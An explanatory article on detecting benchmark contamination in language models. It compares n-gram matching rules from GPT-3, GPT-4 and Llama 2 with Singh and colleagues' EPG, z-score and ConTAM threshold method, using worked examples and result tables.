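The check reliably finds complete copies but not partial ones, and it is more likely to miss a partial copy in a longer item. In an item of 2,000 characters, it would miss the same 150-character match 85% of the time. That matters if the matching part is the question itself and the rest is a passage or instructions.

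OpenAI did not say whether the three draws could pick the same string twice, but forbidding repeats would hardly change the figures. In the 150-character case, the chance would still be 53%.

Soon after GPT-4's release, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, called the method "superficial and sloppy" in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They objected that it wouldn't detect a test problem that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers.

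Whether the check flags a reworded problem depends on how far apart the changes are. In the reprint of Anna's problem, where Anna became Maria and jam became honey, the question has 159 letters without spaces and punctuation, and so 110 possible 50-letter strings. Only the last unchanged stretch is long enough to contain a match. It has 62 letters, including the final "a" that Anna and Maria share, and contains 13 of those strings. The check would flag the problem about 31% of the time. If the reprint had also changed "twenty dollar bill" to "fifty dollar bill", no stretch of 50 letters would have remained unchanged, and the check would always miss the problem.

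The check is much more likely to catch a long problem with a single changed name. If one character in the middle of a 500-character item differs, only 50 of the 451 possible 50-character strings contain it, and the chance that all three draws contain it is about one in 700. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds for short word problems with several edits, which are common in arithmetic benchmarks, but it is too strong as a general statement.

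They suggested comparing embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so paraphrases end up close together. They also conceded that nobody can say objectively how close is too close, so the threshold problem would remain.

They also tested what GPT-4 had memorised by giving it problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Its training data ended that month. Given the title of a problem, it could also produce a link to the contest where the problem appeared. These results make it very likely that GPT-4 benefited from problems it had seen. They don't show how many exam questions the check missed, because OpenAI had used recent Codeforces problems in its own evaluation, and the exam questions couldn't be sorted by date in the same way.

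### The rates OpenAI reported for GPT-4

In Singh and colleagues' summary, the flag rates for the academic benchmarks are 0.6% to 3.4% for MMLU, GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, and 21% to 25% for DROP and HumanEval.

DROP's rate is surprising, given that GPT-3's rule had flagged 93% of it. The two checks compared strings of similar length, since 50 letters without spaces are roughly 10 to 13 English words. Sampling isn't an obvious explanation either, because any string drawn from a passage would match if the corpus contained the whole passage. OpenAI may have drawn the strings from other parts of the items, or the passages may have been missing from GPT-4's corpus or slightly different there. OpenAI published too little about that corpus for outsiders to tell.

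OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on professional and academic exams, where the rates varied much more. The check flagged none of the bar exam. On the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools, it flagged 25% of the verbal questions, 35% of the quantitative questions and both essay prompts. On the LSAT, the equivalent test for law schools, it flagged 39 of 100 questions. Singh and colleagues' summary puts the exams below 4%, which is wrong for several of them.

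The zero for the bar exam fits Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that its questions were new. They inferred this because OpenAI had help from outside collaborators with that exam, whereas most of the other exams were publicly available.

On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 76% of all the questions correctly but 84% of the unflagged ones, so its score went up when OpenAI removed the questions flagged as leaked. The flagged questions may have been harder, or the matches may have given the model little help, and the flag rate can't distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's policy was to report the lower of the two scores for each exam. This prevents a few wrong flags from raising a reported score, but it doesn't help with leaked questions that the check missed, because they count towards both scores.

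In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI wrote that the model had seen a minority of the exam problems in training and that the company believed the results were representative. In its technical documentation, OpenAI acknowledged that the check could produce false positives, and that small differences between an item and the training text could cause false negatives. The check searched only for the question or its context, not the answer. Sometimes it left out the multiple-choice options too, which OpenAI thought might add to the false positives. OpenAI also did not search the much smaller dataset it used to fine-tune GPT-4 with human feedback, because it considered that dataset unlikely to contain any particular question.

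The exam figures are missing from the database behind the 2024 CONDA report, one of the main public records of contamination. Prabhu submitted the benchmark results in *Added Contamination Evidence from GPT4 Tech Report using String matching on GPT-4* and asked whether to add the exams. A maintainer replied that they could skip them for now, because it was unclear how OpenAI had graded the answers. The submission also listed BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, as 100% contaminated. OpenAI had found parts of it in the training data but had given no figure, so Prabhu assumed the maximum. Some rates in a database like this may therefore be assumptions.

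### Why short matches accumulate

An any-match rule is more likely to flag an item by coincidence when the item has more strings to check. Suppose an item that never leaked contains 100 8-grams, and each has a 1% chance of occurring somewhere in the corpus by coincidence. If these chances are independent, the rule has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of wrongly flagging the item. With 25 8-grams the chance would be 22%, and with 500 it would be over 99%.

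Real matches are not independent, because neighbouring 8-grams overlap. If one is part of a common phrase, the next often is too. Matches therefore cluster, which leaves more items with none. If they came in groups of five on average, about 18% of the items in the example would have a match instead of 63%. Longer items would still be more likely to have one.

Rules that require a share of the item to match are much less likely to flag it because of the same coincidences. An item with 100 8-grams has 107 tokens. One accidental match covers eight of them, so the item scores 0.07 under both token coverage and the longest-match rule. To reach a threshold of one half, token coverage would need at least seven matching 8-grams, spread out enough to cover half the tokens. If each 8-gram had an independent 1% chance of matching by accident, this would happen to fewer than one item in 10,000. Adding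 up fragments turns a few coincidences into a flag only when the threshold is very low or coincidences are much more common than in this example.

Sampling also reduces accidental flags, though it misses some real matches. If each of the three strings GPT-4's program drew had a 1% chance of matching by coincidence, the program would flag only about 3% of unleaked items. Its 50-character strings probably match by chance far less often than that.

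GPT-3's researchers met the accumulation problem in their training documents while cleaning the corpus. At first they deleted any document that shared one 13-gram with a benchmark. This affected long documents such as books most, since a whole book could be deleted because a Wikipedia article in a benchmark quoted one line from it. They switched to cutting out the match and the text around it, and deleted a whole document only if this left more than ten pieces. They also ignored 13-grams that occurred in more than ten training documents, which were mostly legal boilerplate, common cultural phrases and similar text. They mentioned no such exemption for flagging benchmark items.

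The problem becomes extreme when the strings are very short. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes training a small model to screen messages to AI systems for harmful requests, mainly in Russian. Before training, the developers removed candidate messages that overlapped too much with their own test sets. Their first rule compared runs of four characters and removed 92% to 96% of the candidates. Four characters are often less than one word, so almost any two messages on the same subject share many such runs. The developers replaced the rule with one that compared runs of three words.

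Their final procedure removed too little. Some stages removed any message with more than 50% overlap, but the stage that supplied most of the data removed only exact copies of whole messages at least 40 characters long. A stricter rule had removed too many harmless messages that the developers had deliberately written on the same topics as harmful ones. After training, they found that 21% of the 1,964 prompts in one of the test sets they had compared against still overlapped with the training data, and at least 176 appeared in it word for word.

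This was a filter for training data, so its removal rate isn't comparable with the share of a benchmark that GPT-3's or Llama 2's rule flagged. But the developers worked with the same kind of data throughout, which isolates one cause of the first rule's failure. The rule's strings were too short to be distinctive.

### Does adding up fragments flag far more items?

None of the four models' developers used a longest-match score, so their rates can't show how many items it would have flagged. The highest rates, including 99% for QuAC and 93% for DROP, came from GPT-3's any-match rule, which doesn't sum matching fragments.

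Llama 2's rule, which did add up fragments, flagged at least 8% of HellaSwag's items as dirty, whereas GPT-3's rule flagged 2%. But the two corpora were about three years apart, so HellaSwag, published in 2019, had more time to spread across the web before the Llama 2 search. Llama 2's rule also counted tokens instead of words, tolerated mismatches and kept punctuation. Any of these differences could have changed the rate.

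Changing only the length of the strings can greatly change how many items are flagged. In Singh and colleagues' search of the corpus for the first Llama models, 34% of PIQA items had at least one match of ten tokens, and 68% had at least one of eight. Changing from GPT-3's corpus to GLaM's raised the share of ANLI items flagged from 20% to 96%. Differences this large can easily hide the effect of choosing between adding up matching fragments and taking the longest one.

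Token coverage can flag more items than the longest-match score even with the same matches and threshold, and how many more depends on the benchmark. At a threshold of one half, the two rules disagree only about items whose matches together cover at least half the text while no single match does. Such items should be rare in benchmarks built from copied passages, where one long match covers most of the text, but could be common in benchmarks of arithmetic problems written from templates.

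## How can rules be compared when nobody knows which items helped the model?

To check directly whether token coverage or the longest-match score is right about an item, we would need a list of the items on which the model had an undue advantage. No such list exists for an ordinary model, because nobody knows how it would have answered a leaked item if the item had not leaked. Singh and colleagues therefore judged the rules by the model's answers. They reasoned that if a rule flags items whose leak helped the model, the model's score should drop when those items are removed.

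### Estimated performance gain

Singh and colleagues define the estimated performance gain (EPG) as the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean subset. GPT-3's developers had made the same comparison to see whether contamination inflated a score. Singh and colleagues also used it to choose between rules, assuming that a rule with a higher EPG identifies contamination better.

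Suppose a rule flags a share c of the items, and the model's accuracy is F on the flagged items and C on the clean ones. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark is the weighted average

A = cF + (1 − c)C.

Subtracting C from both sides gives

EPG = A − C = c(F − C).

The EPG is therefore the flagged share multiplied by the accuracy gap between flagged and clean items. For example, *Llama 2* reports that the rule flagged 2,651 of 10,042 HellaSwag items, or 26.4%. Its largest model answered 89.5% of the flagged items correctly and 80.0% of the others, a gap of 9.5 points. Multiplying 26.4% by 9.5 points gives 2.5 points, which is also the difference between the overall score of 82.5% and the clean score of 80.0%.

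Because the EPG multiplies the gap by the share of items flagged, a large gap on a few items produces a small EPG. If a rule flags two items in 1,000 and the gap is 50 points, the EPG is only 0.1 points. But very different findings can have the same EPG. A rule that flags 10% of items with a gap of 40 points and a rule that flags 80% with a gap of 5 points both have an EPG of 4. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the flagged share and the threshold alongside the EPG.

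### Allowing for chance

A clean subset can have a lower score by luck, especially if it is small. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the EPG by a standard error to get a z-score:

z = EPG / (σ / √N),

where N is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full benchmark. If each answer is simply right or wrong, σ = √(A(1 − A)), which is 0.49 for a model with 60% accuracy. By convention, a z-score above about two counts as unlikely to be luck.

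Suppose a model answers 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 items correctly. Rule 1 flags 400 items. Rule 2 flags the same 400 and another 400.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items | 400 | 800 |
| Correct among them | 280 (70%) | 490 (61.3%) |
| Clean items | 600 | 200 |
| Correct among them | 320 (53.3%) | 110 (55%) |
| EPG | 6.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
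| z-score | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The model correctly answered 210 (52.5%) of the 400 extra items that Rule 2 flagged. Its accuracy was about the same on the items that neither rule flagged, so nothing suggests that the extra matches helped it. They are probably false positives, and including them hides an effect that is clear under Rule 1.

The z-score drops mostly because the clean subset is smaller. The fall in EPG from 6.7 to 5.0 points is well within the noise for 200 items. Even if the model had answered exactly 53.3% of those 200 correctly, leaving the EPG at 6.7, the z-score would have dropped to 1.9. When two thresholds have the same EPG, selecting by z-score picks the one that flags fewer items, which Singh and colleagues consider a conservative choice.

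Llama 2's developers earlier used a similar statistic with fixed thresholds of 20% and 80%. They concluded that contamination had affected a benchmark only if the model scored below average on the items under each threshold and above average on the items over it, by more than two standard errors in all four cases. Singh and colleagues instead search for the threshold with the highest z-score.

### Reading a ConTAM plot

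Two rules that order the items very differently can look alike at a single threshold. Singh and colleagues therefore also plot the EPG against the share of the benchmark flagged, at every threshold. They call this a ConTAM plot, after their Contamination Threshold Analysis Method. The curve begins at zero, where the threshold is so high that the rule flags nothing, and moves right as the threshold falls. In the example, Rule 1 is a point at 40% flagged and an EPG of 6.7, and Rule 2 is a point at 80% flagged and an EPG of 5.0.

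Flagging one more item raises the EPG if the model answered it correctly and lowers the EPG otherwise. The curve therefore rises where the model did better on the newly flagged items than on those still in the clean subset. Singh and colleagues read a rising stretch as mostly true positives and a falling one as mostly false positives. A flat stretch can also consist of false positives, because flagging items like the remaining ones leaves the EPG unchanged on average.

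A curve extends far to the right when its rule gives many items a score above zero. If the curve is still rising at its end, those extra items include leaks that a rule with a shorter curve misses. If it has turned down, they are more likely to be coincidental matches. The right-hand end of a long curve is the least reliable part because few clean items remain there.

The slope of a line from the origin to any point on the curve equals the accuracy gap at that point, because the gap is the EPG divided by the flagged share. The gap is 6.7/0.4, or 16.7 points, for Rule 1 and 5.0/0.8, or 6.3 points, for Rule 2.

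Singh and colleagues modelled the plot on the ROC curve, which shows what share of real cases a classifier catches, and what share of other cases it wrongly flags, as its threshold loosens. Both plots depend only on the order in which a score ranks the items, so researchers can use either to compare scores whose thresholds mean different things. But drawing an ROC curve requires knowing the true status of every item. A ConTAM plot uses correct answers as a stand-in for that status, and its horizontal axis counts all flagged items, not just those wrongly flagged. A score that ranked items at random would follow the diagonal of an ROC plot and stay near zero on a ConTAM plot.

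Given the same matches, token coverage and the longest-match score agree at a threshold of zero, so their curves end at the same point. The comparison depends on which curve rises faster before that point.

### Why one threshold won't do

Singh and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each combination of model and benchmark, because benchmarks differ in how much meaningless overlap they contain. In arithmetic word problems, for example, the EPG increases when a higher threshold moves items that match only in stock wording back into the clean subset. Models also differ, since one may benefit from a partial match that doesn't help another.

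Their results suggest that the best threshold depends more on the benchmark than on the model. The best thresholds had a standard deviation of about 0.02 between models on the same benchmark, compared with 0.1 between benchmarks. For the largest Llama 1 model, the best longest-match threshold was 0.05 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 0.22 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A threshold of 0.05 is so low that, when matches must be at least eight tokens long, it flags every item shorter than 160 tokens that has any match.

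*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a later family of models, describes a less flexible version of this procedure. The developers chose one threshold per benchmark, based on the largest significant EPG across three model sizes.

### Flagged items may be easier anyway

The accuracy gap shows that the model did better on flagged items, but not why. Let F₀ be the accuracy the model would have had on the flagged items if they had not leaked. The gap then splits into two parts:

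EPG = c(F − F₀) + c(F₀ − C).

The first part is the inflation that the flagged items caused. The second is the difference between flagged and clean items that would have existed without a leak. If Rule 1's flagged items were somewhat easy, and the model would have answered 60% of them correctly without a leak, contamination accounts for 4.0 of the 6.7 points and easiness for the other 2.7. Nobody can observe F₀ for an ordinary model, so the EPG alone can't separate the two parts.

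GPT-3's developers found one case where easiness explained the whole gap. In puzzles where the model has to reverse or unscramble a word, their search flagged trivial items, including palindromes such as "kayak = kayak". Removing these made the benchmark harder, so the score fell. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* calls the result a spurious signal.

Models can also score lower on flagged items than on clean ones. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared clean items with items whose question alone, or question and answer, appeared online. On one benchmark, the smallest Llama 1 model correctly answered 76% of the clean items, 58% of those whose question alone appeared online, and 71% of those whose question and answer both did. Seeing a question with its answer is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the flagged items were probably harder,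 or too few for a reliable comparison.

Subject matter is a related problem. Questions about well-known subjects are more likely to share phrases with the web, and the model may do better on them through ordinary learning because it has read more about those subjects. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a lenient rule may detect text that helps a model to generalise, and they describe their whole analysis as correlational. The direct test would be to remove the flagged text from the corpus and retrain the model, which is very expensive for a large model.

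Later studies have tried simpler precautions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) calculated the EPG separately for each MMLU subject category, which reduces the influence of subject matter but not of difficulty within a subject. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, used embeddings to test whether contaminated and uncontaminated claims differed in topic or style. The average similarity was 88.2% within the contaminated group, 89.9% within the uncontaminated group and 87.9% between the two groups. This makes a large difference in topic unlikely, but claims similar in topic and style can still differ in difficulty.

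In a comparison between rules, a bias that favours one rule matters more than a bias that affects all of them equally. Item length could favour one rule. Under both scores, one short match counts for more in a short item. But long items tend to have more matches, and only token coverage adds them up, so the longest-match score favours short items more than token coverage does. If a model does better on short items, the longest-match rule could get a higher EPG without finding any more leaks.

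### A larger gain can reward the wrong rule

A higher EPG does not always mean a better rule. The rule with the highest possible EPG flags exactly the items the model answered correctly. In the 1,000-item example, this rule would leave a clean score of zero and an EPG of 60 points, but it would contain no information about the corpus.

Singh and colleagues reply that their method suits only rules already likely to capture contamination. They warn that searching through arbitrary rules could select one that flags easy items, though they think such a rule probably wouldn't work across many benchmarks. This is a reasonable defence against arbitrary rules, and all four of their scores measure textual overlap. But it is weaker against a bias such as length, which could recur on many benchmarks.

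The same difficulty affects individual items. Only the two largest of the four Llama 1 models solved the GSM8K problem about 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. Singh and colleagues think the partial match with "cars and 73 motorcycles" probably helped them. But larger models are also better at arithmetic, and the matching text had a different number of cars. Singh and colleagues concede that one item can't show whether the match helped, and they rely on groups of items instead.

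In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the maximum-z method on pairs of models that differed only in whether the developers had added test items to the training data. The uncontaminated model in each pair gave the correct score. In simulated benchmarks with 30% of items contaminated, the method usually flagged about 60%.

When each leaked PIQA item had appeared once in training, the uncorrected score was typically wrong by 0.9 points, while the score on the items that the method did not flag was wrong by 9.5. On MMLU with items repeated 64 or 256 times, the method reduced the error from 13.1 points to 2.1. But when the heavily repeated MMLU items were already easy for the uncontaminated model, it increased the error from 0.5 points to 14.8.

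These results don't transfer directly to string matching, because Wei and colleagues ranked items by the probability the model assigned to their text, including the correct answer. That score is likely to be high for items that are easy for the model, whether or not they leaked, whereas an n-gram score doesn't use the model's probabilities. Still, the experiment shows that maximising the z-score doesn't reliably find the right threshold, even when the benchmark is contaminated.

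### Taking the best of many thresholds

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best also makes a lucky result more likely. If a researcher ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The real risk is smaller here because neighbouring thresholds flag mostly the same items, so the tests are far from independent. But researchers can vary other settings too. For token coverage alone, Singh and colleagues tried 20 combinations of four values of n and five minimum counts, each with its own range of thresholds.

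The z-score isn't corrected for this search. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they maximise twice, first over thresholds and then over rules and settings, and that the results may not be significant when many rules are compared. To address this, they also look at the whole ConTAM curve. A steady rise over hundreds of items is more convincing than one high point, although judging a curve by eye doesn't give an error rate.

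The best thresholds were stable across models, which is some evidence that the search was not just picking up noise. This evidence is limited because models of the same family were trained on the same text and tend to get the same items right, so they may also agree on a threshold that did well by chance.

The search also exaggerates the size of the effect, because the threshold with the highest z-score is likely to be one where luck increased the EPG. A researcher could avoid this by choosing the threshold on half of the items and calculating the EPG on the other half, if the benchmark is large enough.

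### Too many flags, too few, or no effect

If a rule flags nearly everything, the clean subset is too small to give a reliable score. GPT-3's developers had this problem with the three reading-comprehension benchmarks where they flagged more than 90% of items. Llama 3's developers had the same problem with benchmarks including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and raising the threshold didn't help. For such cases, Singh and colleagues suggest inspecting the items by hand or testing directly what the model has memorised.

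They say the method also fails when a rule flags very few items. Part of that failure comes from their standard error, which treats the clean subset as a separate sample although it is part of the benchmark it is compared with. When the clean subset is 95% of the benchmark, chance can make the two scores differ only slightly. Suppose a model scores 60% on the 1,000 items, and a rule flags 50 that the model got right. The EPG is 2.1 points and the z-score is 1.3, which looks insignificant. Yet if 50 items were drawn at random from the benchmark, the chance that the model got them all right would be less than one in 100 billion.

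A standard error that allows for the overlap is smaller by a factor of about √c. Using it would give a z-score of 5.9 in this case, 5.3 instead of 3.3 for Rule 1, and 1.6 instead of 1.4 for Rule 2. The published formula therefore puts rules that flag few items at a disadvantage.

Another limit is that the method treats contamination that had no effect as a false positive. Singh and colleagues found many matches with GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark MBPP in the Pythia models' training text, but no significant EPG. They accept that these models may have seen the items but been unable to benefit from them. Llama 3's developers likewise flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but found virtually no effect on the score.

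Singh and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that contamination with no effect hardly changes how to interpret a score. They are right if the aim is to correct one model's score. But the choice is a problem for judging how well a rule recognises leaked text, because a rule that flags the same items can look accurate with a strong model and useless with a weak one.

### Shuffled flags and matched difficulty

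A shuffling test would deal with both the standard error and the search over thresholds. The researcher randomly reassigns the contamination scores among the items, repeats the entire threshold search and records the highest z-score. After a thousand repetitions, the share of shuffles whose highest z-score equals or exceeds the original estimates how often chance alone would produce such a result. The test requires no further corpus searches or model answers.

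Shuffling alone would not have exposed the palindromes. It breaks the link between matching and both easiness and leaks, so a rule that flags easy items would still beat its shuffled versions. The researcher would have to shuffle scores only among items of similar difficulty, length and subject. If the real scores still had a higher EPG than the shuffled ones, easiness would be a much less likely explanation.

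Difficulty has to be measured without using the model under test. One source is other models' answers. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated item difficulty from the results of 12 models, and the estimates remained stable when each model was removed in turn. But if most of the 12 had been trained on the same leaked items, those items would appear easier than they are, and matching on difficulty would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Human results avoid this problem. *Excess Separability* points to GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K whose problems were matched to the originals on how many people solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answer.

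Any such adjustment is an estimate, so a significance test has to account for its uncertainty. In *Excess Separability*, the only nominally significant result had a p-value of 0.0075. The p-value rose to 0.0745 when the author included the uncertainty in his correction for differences between the two sets of items, and he no longer claimed a finding.

Comparing each item with a paraphrase of itself avoids having to match different items. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses this design because a model that relies on the skill should do equally well on both versions, while one that memorised the published wording should do better on the original. To compare matching rules, a researcher could check which rule's flagged items show the larger drop in score from original to paraphrase.

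Rewording can also make an item harder by accident. *CleanScore* (2026) therefore repeats the comparison on a control set of items that were never public, and allows a claim of contamination only if the original wording's advantage is larger than the control set can explain. But its paraphrases keep the numbers and the answer, so a model that learned the problem itself, not just its wording, would do equally well on every version, and the test would miss its unfair advantage.

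## Which rule best picked out inflated scores in the 2024 comparison?

Singh and colleagues compared the four scores by their EPGs, z-scores and ConTAM curves, without shuffling the flags or matching items by difficulty. The longest-match score did best on these measures. It gave a significant EPG in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, while each of the other three gave one in 33 to 37.

### Seven models, 13 benchmarks and two corpora

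The comparison covered seven existing models: four of Meta's Llama 1 models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and three models from Pythia, a family built for research, with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion. The Pythia models were trained on a corpus called the Pile and the Llama models on a different one, so the researchers searched both corpora for text from every benchmark.

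Besides the benchmarks already described, the 13 included PIQA, on everyday physical reasoning; TriviaQA, on general knowledge; COPA, on cause and effect; SIQA, on social situations; and DM Contest, a set of 165 competitive programming problems. The model wrote its own answer in eight benchmarks and picked a letter in MMLU, COPA and SIQA. For HellaSwag and PIQA, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each possible answer and took the most probable answer as its choice.

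The main comparison used the same settings for all four scores: matches of at least eight tokens, a minimum count of one and no skipped tokens. These settings had worked best in earlier tests on the same models and benchmarks.

The study appeared as a preprint in November 2024. In January 2026, the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational-linguistics papers, did not list it on its page for the senior author, Dieuwke Hupkes. The archive doesn't cover machine-learning conferences such as ICML, so the study may have passed peer review elsewhere.

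### Where each score found an effect

Each cell below gives the number of models, out of seven, that had a significant EPG under a given score, with those models' average z-score in brackets.

| Benchmark | N-gram fraction | Token coverage | Token coverage after extension | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | 7 (9.2) | 7 (9.1) | 7 (10.6) | 7 (12.1) |
| HumanEval | 5 (2.3) | 5 (2.8) | 2 (2.3) | 7 (2.6) |
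| HellaSwag | 7 (12.6) | 7 (12.6) | 7 (12.3) | 7 (10.3) |
| MMLU | 3 (2.6) | 3 (2.6) | 2 (2.3) | 7 (7.3) |
| PIQA | 7 (6.7) | 7 (6.5) | 7 (6.3) | 7 (6.2) |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (3.4) |
| MBPP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (2.3) |
| TriviaQA | 6 (4.5) | 5 (5.1) | 7 (5.4) | 7 (4.9) |
| MATH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (3.0) |
| Natural Questions | 2 (2.3) | 2 (2.4) | 1 (2.6) | 1 (2.6) |
| COPA, SIQA, DM Contest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
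| Total | 37 (6.8) | 36 (6.9) | 33 (7.7) | 54 (6.3) |

The longest-match score detected effects on ten benchmarks, and the other scores on seven. Only the longest match detected any on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH. Singh and colleagues say it had the highest average z-score on six benchmarks. In their table, it leads on five and ties on Natural Questions, where it detected an effect in only one model.

### Counting one match or all of them

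The last two columns give the most informative comparison, because token coverage after extension and the longest-match score use the same matches in the same unaltered text and differ only in whether they count every match or just the longest. Counting just the longest raised the number of significant effects from 33 to 54. The other two scores produced 36 and 37, but they also ignore case and punctuation and don't extend matches, so the difference between their results and the longest-match score's could have several causes.

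The gap must come from how the two scores rank the items that have matches, because both scores flag the same items at a threshold of zero. When items were ranked by their longest match, those near the top were more clearly the ones that the models answered correctly, and adding the shorter matches made that pattern less clear. Trying many thresholds makes false alarms more likely, but the researchers did that for both scores, so it doesn't by itself explain the gap.

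The 21 additional effects come from five benchmarks: five each from HumanEval and MMLU, four each from GSM8K and MBPP, and three from MATH. At least 15 involve Llama models. All 11 on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH do, because no rule found a significant EPG for Pythia on those benchmarks. On HumanEval and MMLU, token coverage after extension missed five models each, at most three of them Pythia models, so at least four of these effects also involve Llama. The 21 effects are far from independent, because the four Llama models share a corpus and answered the same questions.

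The evidence is strongest on MMLU, where the average z-score was 7.3 for the longest match and 2.3 for coverage after extension. On the other four benchmarks the longest match averaged between 2.3 and 3.4, not far above the usual cut-off of about two. The MATH result also depends on the contamination threshold. Longest match gave a stable signal for the two larger Llama models. For the two smaller ones the curve rose only slightly, and one happened to reach significance at a single threshold. Singh and colleagues warn that the z-scores make these two smaller models look very different, although their curves are similar.

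The n-gram fraction found 37 effects and token coverage found 36. Both use the same matches, but the n-gram fraction gives much more weight to long unbroken runs, so it should have done clearly better if long runs are what identify useful leaks. One possible reason it didn't is that its runs are less reliable, because a table of hashes can join neighbouring n-grams from different documents. The study doesn't test this, so it is hard to say that unbroken length explains the longest match's success.

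### A higher average from fewer effects

Token coverage after extension has the highest average z-score, 7.7, although it found the fewest effects. The average includes only the model-benchmark pairs where a score found a significant EPG. Token coverage after extension found no significant effects on GSM8K, MBPP and MATH, so these benchmarks don't affect its average. The longest match found 11 modest effects on them, which lower its average to 6.3.

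Averaging over all 70 pairs from the ten benchmarks removes this advantage. If pairs without a significant effect count as zero, the average z-score is 4.8 for the longest match and 3.6 for coverage after extension. Even if the 37 pairs that showed no significant effect under coverage after extension all had z-scores of two, just short of significance, its average would be only 4.7.

However, on the four benchmarks where both scores found an effect in every model, coverage after extension did slightly better, averaging 8.65 compared with 8.38 for the longest match. The longest match's overall lead therefore comes from detecting effects that coverage missed.

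### The best rule differed between the two corpora

Singh and colleagues also name the best score for each benchmark and corpus, and the threshold that gave the highest z-score for each model.

| Benchmark | Best score, Llama 1 | Thresholds | Best score, Pythia | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | Longest match | 0.05–0.06 | N-gram fraction | 0.04–0.06 |
| HumanEval | Longest match | 0.10–0.11 | Longest match | 0.10–0.12 |
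| MMLU | Longest match | 0.08–0.09 | Longest match | 0.09–0.12 |
| GSM8K | Longest match | 0.10–0.12 | No effect found | |
| MBPP | Longest match | 0.08 | No effect found | |
| MATH | Longest match | 0.18–0.22 | No effect found | |
| TriviaQA | Longest match | 0.13–0.23 | Coverage after extension | 0.33–0.35 |
| HellaSwag | Coverage after extension | 0.24–0.26 | Token coverage | 0.17–0.20 |
| PIQA | Token coverage | 0.13 | Token coverage | 0.11–0.16 |
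| Natural Questions | Token coverage | 0.40 | Token coverage | 0.35 |

The longest match was best on seven of ten benchmarks for Llama 1. For Pythia, it was best on only two of the seven benchmarks where any rule found an effect. Some of the leads are too small to mean much. On Big Bench Hard, for example, all four ConTAM curves rise similarly.

The TriviaQA results show that how the text is prepared can matter more than whether a score counts only the longest match or all matches. For the Pythia models, the longest match and coverage after extension did about equally well, and both did better than the two scores that ignore case and punctuation. Singh and colleagues suspect that lowercasing the text and removing punctuation made contamination harder to detect in this case.

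### Why the longest match did worse on HellaSwag

The longest match averaged a z-score of 10.3 on HellaSwag, while the other scores averaged 12.3 to 12.6. It was also slightly lower on PIQA. These are the two benchmarks where the researchers compared the probabilities of whole answers.

They think the scoring method may be responsible. A model tends to assign a sentence a higher probability if parts of it appeared often in the training data. If pieces of the correct ending appeared there on unrelated web pages, each piece could make that ending more probable, even if the question itself was absent. Token coverage counts all these pieces, whereas the longest match counts one at most.

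To examine this, they calculated the longest match separately for different parts of the item. One HellaSwag item describes a man holding a pocket knife while sitting on some rocks in the wilderness. The correct ending is that he "takes a small stone from the flowing river and smashes it on another stone". A match on "holding a pocket knife while" is only in the question, one on "a small stone from the flowing river" is only in the answer, and one on "in the wilderness. Then he takes a small stone" spans both. Counting only matches inside the answer gave higher ConTAM curves on both benchmarks than counting matches anywhere in the item.

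That supports the idea that answer text matters most here, though Singh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It doesn't establish that the matches are leaks, because endings made of common phrases would match more web pages and may also be easier for any language model to recognise as plausible English.

An experiment with translation tests suggests that seeing only the answers helps a model less when it has to write the answer itself. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) deliberately added test sentences to training data. Adding the source sentences together with their translations consistently raised scores, but adding either alone did not. Translation is too different from HellaSwag to settle the question, but the result fits the suspicion that the scoring method causes the HellaSwag pattern.

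Singh and colleagues question whether the extra matches that token coverage finds on HellaSwag are true positives. Their doubt is reasonable, but it also weakens their main argument. If a higher EPG on HellaSwag can come from something other than leaked items, so can the longest match's higher EPG on MMLU or GSM8K.

### Three benchmarks with no effect

No rule produced a significant EPG on COPA, SIQA or DM Contest, but probably for different reasons. The researchers could flag up to about half of the items in COPA and SIQA. COPA had only 100 items, so with half flagged, the standard error on the other 50 could be as much as seven points, and an EPG would have to be about 14 points to be significant. The COPA curves did rise somewhat. SIQA has about 1,900 items, enough to detect an EPG of around three points, so its result is better evidence that the matches didn't raise scores.

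According to the study, no rule flagged anything in DM Contest. Yet its appendix reports that allowing five mismatches raised the coverage scores of DM Contest items by 0.059 on average. An item's score can rise this way only if it has a match to extend, so some of the problems must have had one. Another possible explanation for the lack of flags is that the models solved too few of these difficult problems for any rule to show a drop.

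### The winning matches are very short

The best thresholds for the longest match are typically 0.08 to 0.12, which means that about a tenth of the item has to match. The usual argument for this rule is that a long unbroken copy shows the model probably saw the item itself, but these thresholds don't require a long copy.

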